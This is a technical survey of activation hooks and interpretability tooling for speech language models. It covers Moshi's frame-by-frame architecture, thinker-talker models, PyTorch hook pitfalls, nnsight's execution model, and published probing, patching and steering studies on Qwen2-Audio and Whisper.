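# Hooking and activation-access libraries for multi-stream audio language models

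## Activation hooks and the parts of a speech-to-speech model

Interpretability research studies how a neural network gets from its input to its output. Much of this work depends on reading, and sometimes overwriting, the numbers the network computes along the way. Researchers have good tools for doing this in language models that take in text and produce text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word, stored as an integer). These tools work less well for speech-to-speech models, which take in and produce speech, because those models combine several networks and handle several sequences of tokens at once.

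A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. In PyTorch, the open-source library that researchers use to write most of these networks, a network is a tree of modules. A module is an object that holds some weights and the function that applies them, and large modules contain smaller ones. For example, a transformer with 32 layers has 32 layer modules, each containing an attention module and a feed-forward module. An activation is a tensor (an array of numbers) that the network computes while it processes an input. Activations change with the input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training.

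A hook is a function that a researcher attaches to a module, and PyTorch calls it with the module's input or output every time the module runs. The function can save a copy of that tensor or return a different one, which the rest of the network then uses. This requires no change to the model's source code. The interpretability libraries nnsight and TransformerLens both build on this mechanism and add named places, called hook points, where a user can read or edit an activation.

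Most of what researchers do with this access comes under four headings:

- **Probing** means training a small classifier, usually a linear one, to predict some property from an activation, for example whether the user is about to stop talking. A good score shows that the information is present in the activation. It doesn't show that the model uses it.
- **The logit lens** decodes an intermediate activation through the model's output layer. If $h$ is the activation after some middle layer and $W$ is the output matrix, the lens computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W\,\mathrm{norm}(h))$, which gives the tokens the model would favour if it stopped at that layer.
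- **Activation patching** replaces an activation from one run with the matching activation from another run. If the output changes, the replaced activation had some causal effect on it.
- **Steering** adds a chosen vector to an activation to change behaviour: $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

All four require the researcher to know which module ran, when it ran, and what the activation at a given position represents. This is easy in a text model because each new token takes one forward pass, every layer runs once in that pass, and each position belongs to one token.

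### One 80-millisecond frame through Moshi

Moshi, from the Paris laboratory Kyutai, is a good worked example because the paper *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré et al., 2024) gives the size of nearly every part. The model is full-duplex, meaning it continuously takes in the user's audio and produces its own, including silence, with no explicit turns.

Moshi processes speech in frames, which are timesteps of 80 milliseconds, so there are 12.5 frames per second. In each frame the model handles several streams, which are parallel sequences of tokens. Hugging Face's *Moshi* documentation page lists three: the user's audio, Moshi's audio and Moshi's text. The text stream, which Défossez and colleagues call the Inner Monologue, is a running transcript of Moshi's speech, and no stream transcribes the user's speech.

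Sound has to become tokens before a transformer can model it this way. A codec is a network that turns a waveform into discrete tokens and back. Moshi's codec, Mimi, takes in audio at 24,000 samples a second and divides it into frames of 1,920 samples. Convolutions and an eight-layer transformer compress each frame into a vector of 512 numbers. Mimi then represents the vector with one entry from each of eight codebooks. Each codebook is a token vocabulary made up of 2,048 learned vectors, and the token is the index of the entry that fits best. Kyutai trained the first codebook to carry mostly linguistic content, so its tokens are called "semantic". The other seven hold acoustic detail, each encoding what the acoustic codebooks before it left over. Together, the eight codebooks use 1.1 kilobits per second.

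One frame of conversation then goes like this:

1. Mimi's encoder turns the latest 80 milliseconds of the user's audio into eight tokens.
2. The model looks up a learned vector for each of 17 tokens: the user's eight, the eight audio tokens that Moshi produced in the previous step, and the one text token from that step. It adds the 17 vectors together.
3. The backbone runs once on the sum. This is the large transformer that runs along time, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. Kyutai started it from Helium, its own text model with 7 billion parameters, and gave it a context of 3,000 frames, or four minutes.
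4. A linear layer turns the backbone's output into scores for 32,000 text tokens, and the model samples one.
5. The depth transformer, a small network with 6 layers and a width of 1,024, runs eight times inside the frame. Each run scores the 2,048 entries of one codebook and samples an audio token.
6. Mimi's decoder turns eight audio tokens into 80 milliseconds of sound, and the new tokens go back in at step 2 of the next frame.

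(One simplification: Moshi's seven acoustic tokens run a frame behind its semantic token, so the decoder pairs tokens from two neighbouring steps. With the 80 milliseconds needed to collect a frame, that accounts for the model's theoretical latency of 160 milliseconds. Défossez and colleagues measured about 200 in practice.)

The equations are short. Write $V_{s,k}$ for token $k$ of step $s$, with the text token as $k=1$, and $V_s$ for all 17 tokens of that step. Then

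$$z_s = \mathrm{Backbone}(V_0,\dots,V_{s-1}), \qquad \ell_{s,1} = \mathrm{Lin}(z_s), \qquad \ell_{s,k} = \mathrm{Depth}(z_s, V_{s,1},\dots,V_{s,k-1}) \ \text{ for } k>1,$$

where each $\ell$ is a set of scores over a vocabulary. The depth transformer has no other access to the past. Whatever it uses about the conversation so far arrives through $z_s$, a single vector of 4,096 numbers, and the rest of its input is tokens from the current frame. That makes $z_s$ an obvious first place to attach a hook.

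The text token in step 4 is usually padding, because Moshi samples 12.5 text tokens per second and English speech needs only three or four. Défossez and colleagues report that about 65% of text tokens are padding in conversational English. A second special token marks the end of a stretch of padding, and they found that forcing the model to sample it makes Moshi start talking immediately. This controls the model without changing any activations, which makes it a useful baseline for steering turn-taking.

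The parts run at very different rates over one second of conversation:

| Part of Moshi | Size | Runs per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mimi encoder | convolutions and 8 transformer layers | 12.5 |
| Backbone | 32 layers, width 4,096 | 12.5 |
| Text output layer | 32,000 tokens | 12.5 |
| Depth transformer | 6 layers, width 1,024 | 100 |
| Mimi decoder | 8 transformer layers and convolutions | 12.5 |

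Hooks on every backbone layer would therefore fire a combined 400 times a second, and hooks on every depth layer 600 times. The backbone still produces more data, because its vectors are four times as wide. At two bytes per number, its layer outputs come to about 3.3 megabytes a second, or roughly a gigabyte for a five-minute conversation. The depth transformer adds a little over a third of that.

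Kyutai split the work between two transformers to make streaming practical. Eight codebooks at 12.5 frames a second make 100 audio tokens a second for one speaker. A single transformer that handled them one after another would need 30,000 steps for five minutes of audio, and Défossez and colleagues judged 100 steps a second incompatible with streaming. With the split, the large transformer takes one step per frame, or 3,750 steps for the same five minutes, and the small one handles the tokens within each frame.

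Hugging Face's Transformers version of Moshi has separate classes for the backbone, the depth transformer and Mimi, which makes the parts easy to find. But its generation function can't take live user input, so it treats the user as silent once generation starts. Hugging Face recommends Kyutai's original code for real-time streaming. An experiment on interruptions needs either that code or a recording of both sides of the conversation as input.

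### Three designs for models that take in speech

Other laboratories have divided the work differently, and the division decides where the activations of interest sit.

Qwen2-Audio, which Alibaba released in 2024, takes in audio and produces text. An audio encoder turns the recording into a series of vectors, and a language model processes them alongside the text prompt, then generates text as any other language model would. Tools built for text models need the least adjustment here, because the encoder is the only unfamiliar part and the model doesn't generate speech.

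Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni also speak. In both, a thinker produces text, a talker turns the thinker's output into speech tokens, and a vocoder turns those tokens into a waveform. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) lists the sizes for Qwen3-Omni, the larger system. Its thinker has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token, and its talker has 3 billion, with 0.3 billion active. The talker predicts the first codebook of each frame, and an 80-million-parameter module predicts the rest, much as the depth transformer does in Moshi. A 200-million-parameter convolutional network called Code2Wav then produces the sound. Qwen2.5-Omni had a simpler talker, which produced a single track of speech tokens, but a heavier vocoder, a diffusion model that rendered the tokens in blocks, so no sound came out until a block was full.

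In Qwen3-Omni, the thinker's steps don't line up in time with the talker's. Each talker step produces 80 milliseconds of sound, while each thinker step produces one text token, whose spoken length varies. Parameter count is also a poor guide to how long each module takes to run. By the Qwen team's figures for a single user, the thinker takes about 13 milliseconds per token and the talker about 7, while the 80-million-parameter codebook module takes 14 per frame and the vocoder 3. The total is around 37 milliseconds of computation for every 80 milliseconds of speech.

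Full-duplex models are the third design, with Moshi as the standard example. Its closest relative is NVIDIA's PersonaPlex. In *PersonaPlex*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Moshi so that users can choose the model's role and voice, keeping the architecture and three input streams. Hook code for Moshi's original implementation should therefore carry over with few changes. PersonaPlex is also much better at conversation. In the paper's tests on user interruptions, a GPT-4o judge gave its answers an average score of 4.21, against 0.77 for Moshi.

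PersonaPlex's system prompt occupies the same streams as the conversation, so a researcher who averages activations over a whole run has to cut out the prompt frames first. A voice sample plays on the model's audio stream while the text stream holds padding, then the role description goes in on the text stream while the model's audio stays silent. A 440 Hz tone replaces the user's audio throughout.

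The last two designs can overlap, because "full-duplex" describes how a model behaves in conversation and "thinker and talker" describes how it is built. *Duopra* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that is both. In each one-second unit, the thinker produces a control token for listening or speaking, along with any text, and the talker voices that text using the thinker's hidden states. A full-duplex model therefore does not necessarily use 80-millisecond frames or have a backbone that takes in both speakers' codec tokens.

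Hooks require access to a model's weights, so they can't be used on models offered only through an API. Among open models that accept audio, Meta's Muse-Spark-Open looks strong as of December 2026. It scored 52.4 overall on the benchmark in *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (2026), which tests how well models interpret spoken requests, compared with 27.3 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni. But it has 816 billion parameters, which take about 1.6 terabytes at two bytes each, and few interpretability groups will want to start with a model that large.

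The thinker-talker family has become less open. Alibaba launched Qwen3.5-Omni in March 2026 only as an API service, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video*. The Qwen team's report on the next version, *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), describes the same thinker-talker architecture and mentions speech output. But the French news article *Alibaba lance Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, un modèle d'IA omnimodal capable de produire des vidéos* describes a hosted service that returns only text, with no public weights at launch. Qwen3-Omni, which has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, is still the practical choice for research on a Qwen model that speaks. MiniCPM-o 4.5 is an alternative with a similar chain of parts. The *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* (2026), which covers software for serving such models, lists it as a language model followed by a speech-token generator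 and a vocoder, with support for both ordinary chat and full-duplex use.

Most of the new open models are full duplex. In *DuplexAct*, Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Moshi, MiniCPM-o 4.5, Raon-SpeechChat, BayLing-Duplex and FLM-Audio. Those five and Freeze-Omni were the only open ones that supported live two-way interaction with time-aligned transcripts and audio. A steering experiment on live conversation would need roughly the same features. Two other models, NVIDIA's VoiceChat and Dessa, from the payments company Block, are too recent to have much of a record. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) presents VoiceChat as an open model that can also call tools. Block's *Dessa* page says the company trained Dessa from scratch on recorded conversation, without any text.

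### Text-model assumptions that no longer hold

Tools for text models treat each position as one token. In Moshi's backbone, each position is a frame, and its vector starts as the sum of 17 embeddings from three streams (the user's audio, Moshi's audio and Moshi's text). If a probe detects laughter at a position, the researcher can't tell from the position who laughed. Similarly, patching the activation at one position replaces whatever it contains about all three streams at once.

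They also rely on each module running once per step. Moshi's backbone does, but a hook on a depth transformer layer fires eight times per frame. Many hook functions store the output in a dictionary under the module's name, so on a depth layer they would keep only the eighth output and raise no error. A steering hook would add its vector eight times, once for each codebook, even if the researcher wanted to affect only the semantic token.

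The logit lens is designed for models with one output vocabulary, but Moshi has a vocabulary of 32,000 text tokens and eight codebooks of 2,048 audio tokens for its own speech. The text lens works naturally on the backbone because a linear layer computes the text scores directly from $z_s$. Audio tokens have no such shortcut because their scores exist only at the end of the depth transformer, in a space of a different width. The lens is easier to apply to Qwen3-Omni's talker, which has a linear layer for its first codebook. Even then, the lens returns a codebook index, which is meaningless to a reader until someone works out which sounds it corresponds to. A model like Dessa, trained without text, has no words to decode into.

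Finally, text-model tools are built for a single network. A hook on Moshi's backbone never fires for Mimi or the depth transformer, and a hook on a thinker never fires for the talker or the vocoder. The vLLM-Omni team's serving software can run these parts in separate processes or on separate machines. Yet a change in one network can damage the output of another. When Chen and colleagues trained Duopra, updating the thinker shifted the hidden states that the talker depends on, which can make the speech less intelligible. To avoid this, they froze the thinker and retrained only the small projector between the two. A steering vector in the thinker shifts the same hidden states, so if steering garbles the speech, the fault may lie in the talker's response to unfamiliar input, and the thinker's text is worth checking separately.

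## Plain PyTorch hooks and how speech researchers use them

Hooks are the lowest-level way to reach a running model's activations from Python. They work on anything built from PyTorch modules, including a codec or a depth transformer, so researchers can use them even when no interpretability library supports a model. But researchers have to know how the model's code calls its modules.

### Capturing and steering one layer

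When model code runs `layer(x)`, Python invokes the module's `__call__` method, which runs the hooks as well as the module's own computation. One call goes like this:

1. PyTorch passes the module's inputs to any forward pre-hooks. If a pre-hook returns a value, PyTorch uses it as the new input.
2. The module's `forward` method computes the output.
3. PyTorch passes the inputs and the output to any forward hooks. If a forward hook returns a value, that value replaces the output for the rest of the network. If it returns `None`, the output stays as it was.
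4. If the researcher asks for gradients afterwards, PyTorch passes them to any backward hooks.

These lines save the output of one layer:

```python
saved = []

def capture(module, args, output):
    hidden = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    saved.append(hidden.detach().to("cpu", copy=True))

handle = layer.register_forward_hook(capture)
try:
    with torch.no_grad():
        model(**inputs)
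finally:
    handle.remove()
```

Here `layer` is the module of interest, which the researcher can find by name with `model.named_modules()`. Registering the hook returns a handle, and calling `handle.remove()` detaches the hook. The `finally` block does this even if the forward pass raises an exception.

During generation, the hook fires once per forward pass. With the usual cache of earlier positions, the first pass covers the whole prompt and each later pass covers one new position. Generating 50 tokens therefore leaves 50 tensors in the list, and the first is much longer than the rest.

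Steering the same layer takes a hook that returns something:

```python
def steer(module, args, output):
    if isinstance(output, tuple):
        return (output[0] + alpha * v,) + output[1:]
    return output + alpha * v

handle = layer.register_forward_hook(steer)
```

The vector `v` must match the layer's width, device and number format. PyTorch adds it at every position, but multiplying it by a mask of ones and zeros limits the addition to chosen positions. For activation patching, the hook would instead return a tensor that a capture hook saved in another run.

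If a steering hook and a capture hook are on the same layer, PyTorch runs them in the order they were registered, so a capture hook registered second records the steered activation. Registering a hook with `prepend=True` puts it first. Models that pass tensors by name may also need `with_kwargs=True`, because hooks otherwise receive only positional arguments.

Pre-hooks are useful when two parts of a model take the same activation as input. In Moshi, a forward hook on the backbone's last module changes $z_s$ for both the text output layer and the depth transformer, while a pre-hook on the text output layer changes only the text scores. Pre-hooks also give access to single attention heads. An attention module normally joins its heads' outputs into one vector before the output projection, so a pre-hook on the projection can slice out each head's output.

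Backward hooks receive the gradient of some score with respect to a module's inputs and outputs. Their main use here is attribution patching, a cheap approximation to activation patching. If $a$ is an activation from the run under study, $a'$ is the matching one from another run, and $m$ is the score, then

$$\Delta m \approx (a' - a)\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

One backward pass estimates the effect of patching at every layer and position, whereas real patching needs a new run for each. Gradients can't pass through a sampled token, though, so in free-running speech generation the estimate misses any effect an activation has by changing later tokens. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register module full backward hook*, a backward hook also makes the module receive views of its input tensors, and code that modifies those views in place will raise an error.

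### Mistakes that raise no error

Some layers return a tensor, and others return a tuple containing the hidden state followed by extras such as attention weights. Both functions above check for this because a wrong guess can go unnoticed. `output[0]` is the hidden state if the output is a tuple, but it is the first item of the batch if the output is a tensor. Old scripts that expect tuples may therefore take the first batch item by mistake. Each layer returns the hidden state directly in the example code in Transformers' *model output tracing*, which documents version 5 of Hugging Face's model library.

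A hook can also change the model by accident, since any returned value counts as an edit. Take this attempt at a one-line capture hook:

```python
lambda module, args, output: cache.setdefault("layer16", output)
```

Python's `setdefault` stores a value only the first time, but always returns the stored one. The hook's first call is therefore harmless, but every later call replaces the layer's output with the first activation. A text model would probably crash, because the first activation covers a whole prompt and the next covers one token. Moshi's streaming code takes in one frame at a time, so the shapes match and the layer repeats its output for the first frame for the rest of the conversation.

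Leftover hooks are another common problem. If someone runs a notebook cell twice without removing the first hook, the model gets the steering vector twice.

A saved tensor stays in GPU memory for as long as the list refers to it. If PyTorch is tracking gradients, the intermediate results that led to the tensor stay in memory too. `detach()` removes the link to those results, and copying the tensor to the CPU frees the GPU memory. Moshi's backbone outputs take up about a gigabyte per five-minute conversation, so keeping them all on the GPU would fill an 80-gigabyte card before the hundredth recording.

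### What hooks can't reach

A hook receives only a module's inputs and outputs, not the values computed in between. The residual additions inside a transformer layer are written as `+` in the `forward` method, and the softmax in attention is usually a function call rather than a module. In *How to access raw attention logits?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user wanted the attention scores before the softmax. The answer was to modify the library or use hooks. But most models have no module boundary at that point, so a researcher would have to hook the query and key projections and redo the multiplication, including any position encoding and scaling.

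A hook may be unable to read attention weights after the softmax, because fused attention kernels such as FlashAttention compute the result in blocks and never store the full matrix of weights. Transformers can load most models with `attn_implementation="eager"`, which stores the matrix but is somewhat slower and uses more memory. *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya, 2026) uses these weights from all 1,024 heads of Qwen2-Audio. For a prompt of 1,000 positions, the full matrices contain about a billion numbers, or 2 gigabytes at two bytes each. The method only uses the weights from the last prompt position, which take about 2 megabytes, so a hook that kept only that row from each head would save nearly all the storage.

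Hooks run only when the code calls the module itself, as in `layer(x)`, and not when it calls `layer.forward(x)`. Codecs usually have separate `encode` and `decode` methods, so a hook on the codec object doesn't run when the model calls `codec.encode(audio)`, although hooks on the layers inside it normally do. Similarly, PyTorch's own `MultiheadAttention` contains an output projection module but uses that module's weights directly without calling it, so the pre-hook method for single heads fails there. Compiled code can also skip hooks, which is mostly a problem for live streaming.

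A simple test is to count how often each hook fires and compare that with the expected number of runs per frame. A count of zero means the model took a code path that bypasses the hook. PyTorch has a global hook for this purpose that fires for every module in the program. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.module* warns that this global hook is meant only for debugging and profiling.

### Hidden states without writing a hook

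Hugging Face Transformers can return activations without any hook code. With `output_hidden_states=True`, the result includes the hidden state after the embedding and after each layer, and `output_attentions=True` adds the attention weights. These fields are empty by default, as Hugging Face's *Model outputs* explains. They are often enough for a probe or a logit lens on a recording. In many models, the last hidden state has already gone through the final normalization, so a logit lens that normalizes it again will give slightly wrong scores.

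In version 5, the library collects these outputs with its own forward hooks. Each model class lists which module class produces each output. For example, `hidden_states` come from the decoder layers. When a user asks for an output, the library hooks every module of the listed class, gathers the results in order and adds them to what the model returns. A helper called `OutputRecorder` handles special cases, such as separating self-attention from cross-attention when both use the same class.

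The Hugging Face developer Cyrilvallez (2026) made the change in February with *[core] Faster and thread-safe check_model_inputs implementation*, which replaced an older mechanism that rewrote the modules' `forward` methods on every call. If two threads used the model at once, as could easily happen in a web demo, the old version mixed up their outputs and leaked memory. Version 4 never got the fix. The benchmark for the change also gives an idea of how much time hooks add. On Llama 3.1 8B with a short input, a forward pass took 33.3 milliseconds without capture and 34.1 when capturing attention weights, about 2% longer. Copying activations to the CPU would take additional time.

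The built-in route can also fail silently. An early version 5 release returned `None` when users asked CLIP, an image and text model, for attention weights. Transformers' *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned* traces this to outer classes that didn't pass on what the inner encoder returned. Speech models also nest one network inside another, so their output fields are worth checking for `None`. If a user builds a model directly with a custom layer class, the recorder still looks for the original class, so its hooks never fire. Loading with `from_pretrained` avoids this for replacements that the user has registered with the library.

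The bigger limitation is that this mechanism returns activations only after the forward pass has finished, too late to change them. In Transformers, *[Doc] MoE routing capture and replay recipe* illustrates this with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, as Qwen3-Omni's thinker and talker do. A recorder is enough to log which experts the model picks, but the recipe swaps in a modified router to replay those choices in another run. To steer or patch activations, users need their own hooks or a library that wraps hooks.

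### Reading activations in speech models

Published studies of speech models have used all of these operations, mostly on models that take in audio and output text. Qwen2-Audio appears in six of the seven studies covered here.

In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to Qwen2-Audio, its predecessor Qwen-Audio and a similar model, DeSTA2. They gave each model a clip and a prompt that ended in an unfinished sentence, such as "The speaker's gender is", and checked at every layer whether the correct label scored higher than the other options. The score generally rose with depth on clips the models got right, but on those they got wrong it peaked partway and then fell, which suggests that the later layers lost information the earlier ones had. Feeding activations from the better layers into deeper ones raised accuracy by 16.3% in relative terms, without any training.

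Probes can also be more accurate than a model's own answers. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Whisper-large-v3, OpenAI's speech recognition model, whose encoder Qwen2-Audio also uses. A probe on encoder layer 25 identified the speaker's gender 94.6% of the time, compared with 87.8% when they asked Qwen2-Audio. Another probe, on decoder layer 22, told perfect transcripts from very bad ones with 93.4% accuracy, an easier task than spotting ordinary errors.

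The same study adapts the logit lens to encoders, which have no output vocabulary. The team took the activation from a middle encoder layer, applied the encoder's final normalization and passed the result to the decoder. With hooks, this only requires replacing the last encoder layer's output with the saved output of an earlier layer. Whisper mostly produced empty strings or stray punctuation from layers 0 to 22. Qwen2-Audio produced the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" at some layer for 390 of 400 recordings, whatever their language. The researchers suspect that the model had memorized it from a dataset of emotional speech.

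A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained without labels to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. In *AR&D*, Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on Qwen2-Audio's activations after layers 5, 16 and 26. They had other models name the features from the clips that activated them most, then compared the names with human labels for a separate set of sounds. At layer 26, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.60, compared with 0.08 for the model's raw activations.

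### Patching recordings into each other

Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, asked where audio information enters the text part of the sequence. They tested two DeSTA models, Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and Mistral's Voxtral, with three runs per question. The clean run used the real clip and the corrupted run used silence of the same length, which keeps the positions aligned. The patched run also used silence, but took the activations at all text positions in one layer from the clean run. If $P$ is the probability of the correct answer, the recovery rate is

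$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

At the last layer this equals 1 by construction, because the model's answer is computed from the last text position. In the Qwen models the value stayed near zero through the early layers and rose sharply somewhere between layers 18 and 31. In the DeSTA models it climbed gradually and levelled off after layer 15, and in Voxtral it peaked even earlier for emotion and gender.

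*Beyond Transcription* examines how Whisper sometimes gets stuck and repeats a phrase hundreds of times. On 102 recordings that tend to cause this, the researchers replaced the output of one decoder component at a time with its output from a clean recording. This patching fixed 76% of cases when applied to cross-attention, the part of the decoder that reads the audio, in layer 23. Patching a single head in layer 18, one of 640 cross-attention heads, fixed 78.1%. Patching self-attention or feed-forward modules had no measurable effect.

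Modica and Landin's (2025) master's thesis, *Locating and interpreting factual association in Speech Language Models*, comes closest to the problems of speech-to-speech models. They studied Spirit LM, a version of Llama 2 with added speech tokens that can take in and produce both text and speech. They gave it unfinished factual sentences as text or speech, added noise to the embeddings of the subject, and restored one activation at a time. Finding the subject's tokens is simple in text, but for speech they had to align the audio with its transcript using a speech recognition model. Speech prompts averaged 63 tokens, against 10 for text, so restoring every position in all 32 layers takes about 2,000 runs per spoken prompt, compared with 320 for a written one.

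Adding the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 49 percentage points for text prompts but only 1.9 for speech. The difference is weak evidence of where the model stores facts, because Spirit LM completed only 11% of the spoken prompts correctly, against 74% of the written ones, so the noise had few correct spoken answers to disrupt. On the 70 spoken prompts it got right, the drop was 16.9 points. The pattern of effects looked similar to that for text, with a weak signal around the last token of the subject, but 70 prompts is a small sample.

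### Steering towards a task or towards the audio

The most recent study, *Steering Speech-Language Models* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026), uses almost exactly the steering hook shown earlier. The researchers built a "transcribe this" vector for Qwen2-Audio and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. They ran the same 300 clips with transcription instructions and with other instructions, such as summarizing or translating, and recorded the activation at the last prompt token. The vector is the difference between the two average activations. They then searched for the best layer and strength, and layers 10 to 16 worked best in Qwen2-Audio.

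The table shows Qwen2-Audio's average word error rate on LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings. Rates can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.

| Vector | No prompt | With a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 239.9% | 4.18% |
| Random, same length | 196.7% | 4.31% |
| Transcription | 8.35% | 3.75% |

So the vector can almost replace the instruction, and it still helps a little when the instruction is there. Without a prompt, using a position mask to steer only the text positions gave an error rate of 14.90%, much worse than the 8.35% from steering every position, although the team had expected that steering the audio positions might damage the audio content. With the vector alone, however, the model often kept writing after the recording had ended.

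Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya steered Qwen2-Audio to rely more on its audio input. They picked the 20 heads whose attention to the audio best predicted a correct answer, ran each question once with the clip and once with silence, and took the difference in activations between the two runs in the layers that contain those heads. Adding this difference to the final activation raised accuracy on a 1,000-question audio benchmark from 49.20% to 57.25%. The same procedure with 20 random heads gained only 2.2 points. The method doubles the number of forward passes because every new question needs its own silent run.

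Faisal and colleagues steered the model by setting a feature of their sparse autoencoder to a chosen value and decoding the result into an activation. This moved between 47% and 75% of the model's answers to the target emotion or gender, compared with 4% to 13% for raw activations. A decoded activation is never a perfect copy of the original, so replacing the layer's output with it adds some error. A hook can avoid most of this error by adding to the original output only the difference between the decoded activations with and without the edit.

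These results are fairly consistent across Qwen2-Audio's 32 layers. Task instructions are easiest to steer at layers 10 to 16. The heads that Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya selected are in layers 14 to 26, which overlaps with the range where Chen, Huang and Lee saw audio information reach the text positions. Yang and colleagues found that the correct label emerges latest, at layers 24 to 30 on average. The methods differ enough to make the agreement meaningful, although three of the studies share prompts, data or model family, and none tested the whole sequence.

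### The tools behind these results

Only two of the seven papers name a tool for accessing activations. Yang and colleagues used the Patchscopes toolkit, which Google researchers built for decoding and patching activations in text models. Modica and Landin wrote MultimodalCausalTracer, based on Meng and colleagues' causal tracing code, which was also built for text models. Patchscopes and Meng and colleagues' code both rely on PyTorch forward hooks.

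| Study | Activations it used | Simplest way to get them | Tool in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Last prompt position, every layer | `output_hidden_states` | Patchscopes toolkit |
| *Beyond Transcription* | Encoder and decoder layers, attention modules, single heads | Forward hooks and pre-hooks | None |
| Faisal and colleagues | Outputs of three layers | Forward hooks | None |
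| Chen, Huang and Lee | Text positions, every layer | Forward hooks | None |
| Modica and Landin | Layers, attention and feed-forward modules | Forward hooks | MultimodalCausalTracer |
| Baroudi and colleagues | Output of one layer at a time | Forward hook | None |
| Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya | Attention weights, head outputs, final activation | Eager attention and pre-hooks | None |

The missing information makes replication harder. For example, "layer 16" can refer to two different layers. Entry 16 of Transformers' `hidden_states` is the output of the sixteenth layer, because entry 0 is the embedding, but a hook on `layers[16]` gets the output of the seventeenth. Baroudi and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by defining site 0 as the embedding output, and other papers could do the same in one sentence.

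None of the seven studies measured speech output. Six used models that output only text. Modica and Landin studied only text answers because they had limited time and computing power, but they suggest trying Moshi next. The closest precedent Baroudi and colleagues cite is a text-to-speech study in which other researchers changed the emotion of a synthetic voice by adding the difference between emotional and neutral activations.

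## nnsight: tracing a forward pass

nnsight is an open-source Python library for reading and editing the activations of any PyTorch model without writing hooks. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project led by Northeastern University, develops the library and runs a remote service for models that are too large for most laboratories.

The user opens a block of code called a trace and refers to activations as if the model had already computed them:

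```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with model.trace("Moshi listens while it talks"):
    model.transformer.h[3].output[:] += alpha * v
    late = model.transformer.h[9].output.save()
```

The first line in the block steers layer 3, and the second saves the output of layer 9. NDIF's *nnsight* guide for version 0.8.4 (November 2026) introduces models through the `TransformersModel` class, while older tutorials use `LanguageModel`.

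*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) compares this style with plain hooks on Llama 3.1 8B. Setting three neurons in layer 16 to 10 made the model complete "The truth is the" with "lie". This intervention took six lines with a hook and three with nnsight. The difference grows in experiments that access many modules, because each access point needs its own hook.

### How the trace and the model take turns

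nnsight wraps every module in the model in an object called an Envoy. The Envoys form the same tree as the modules and use the same names, so `model.transformer.h[3]` in the example is the Envoy for layer 3. Each one has an `.input` and an `.output`, and the example runs like this:

1. nnsight reads the source code of the block, compiles it into a function and stops Python from running the block in the usual way.
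2. The function starts in a separate worker thread. It gets as far as the first `.output`, for layer 3, and waits.
3. nnsight attaches a hook to layer 3, and the model's forward pass runs up to that layer.
4. The hook hands the layer's output to the worker thread and removes itself. The forward pass pauses.
5. The worker thread adds the steering vector and continues to the next `.output`, for layer 9, where it waits again. The forward pass resumes with the edited activation.
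6. The same exchange happens at layer 9. The block then ends, the model finishes, and nnsight copies the saved values back into the user's variables.

The model and the block never compute at the same time, so a slow line in the block delays the model. However, nnsight hooks only the modules the block accesses, and it removes the hooks afterward.

Because the worker thread receives real tensors, ordinary Python works inside the block, including `print` and `if`. Only values marked with `.save()` or `nnsight.save()` are available after the block. A saved tensor can still be the tensor the model is using, so a later in-place edit changes the saved version too. Calling `.clone()` before `.save()` prevents this.

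The library originally worked differently, and descriptions of the old design are still common. In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, the block built an intervention graph, a record of the operations the user wanted, and nothing ran until the block ended. The graph had "getter" edges, which took values out of the model, and "setter" edges, which put values back in. The graph was valid as long as no edit depended on a value computed later in the forward pass. Users could therefore write their reads in any order, which the current design doesn't allow.

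### Requests must follow execution order

A block has to access modules in the order the model runs them. If it accesses layer 9 and then layer 3, layer 3 has already run by the second access, and nnsight raises an error. NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices*, written for nnterp, a companion package that gives modules standard names, calls this the critical rule. The rule also applies within a layer, where the attention output comes before the feed-forward output, which comes before the output of the whole layer.

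Qwen2-Audio runs the audio encoder first, then the projector that converts the encoder's vectors to the language model's width, and then the language model's layers. In each frame, Moshi runs the backbone, the text output layer and then the depth transformer. A user who isn't sure of the order has to read the model's `forward` method, because the printed module tree lists modules in the order the code created them.

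The rule also determines which experiments need two runs. *Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) studies how well audio models remember sounds over several turns of conversation. The researchers replaced the activation at the last position of a case where the model failed with one from a similar case where it succeeded. They took the donor activation from the layer where a probe worked best. In Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, they also tried inserting it eight layers earlier and up to four layers later. Inserting it at the same layer worked best in Qwen2.5-Omni, while inserting it four layers later worked best in Qwen2-Audio.

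They used a plain PyTorch hook for this. In nnsight, inserting the activation eight layers earlier takes two traces, because the deeper layer's activation doesn't exist yet when the earlier layer runs. The first trace saves the donor activation, and the second inserts it.

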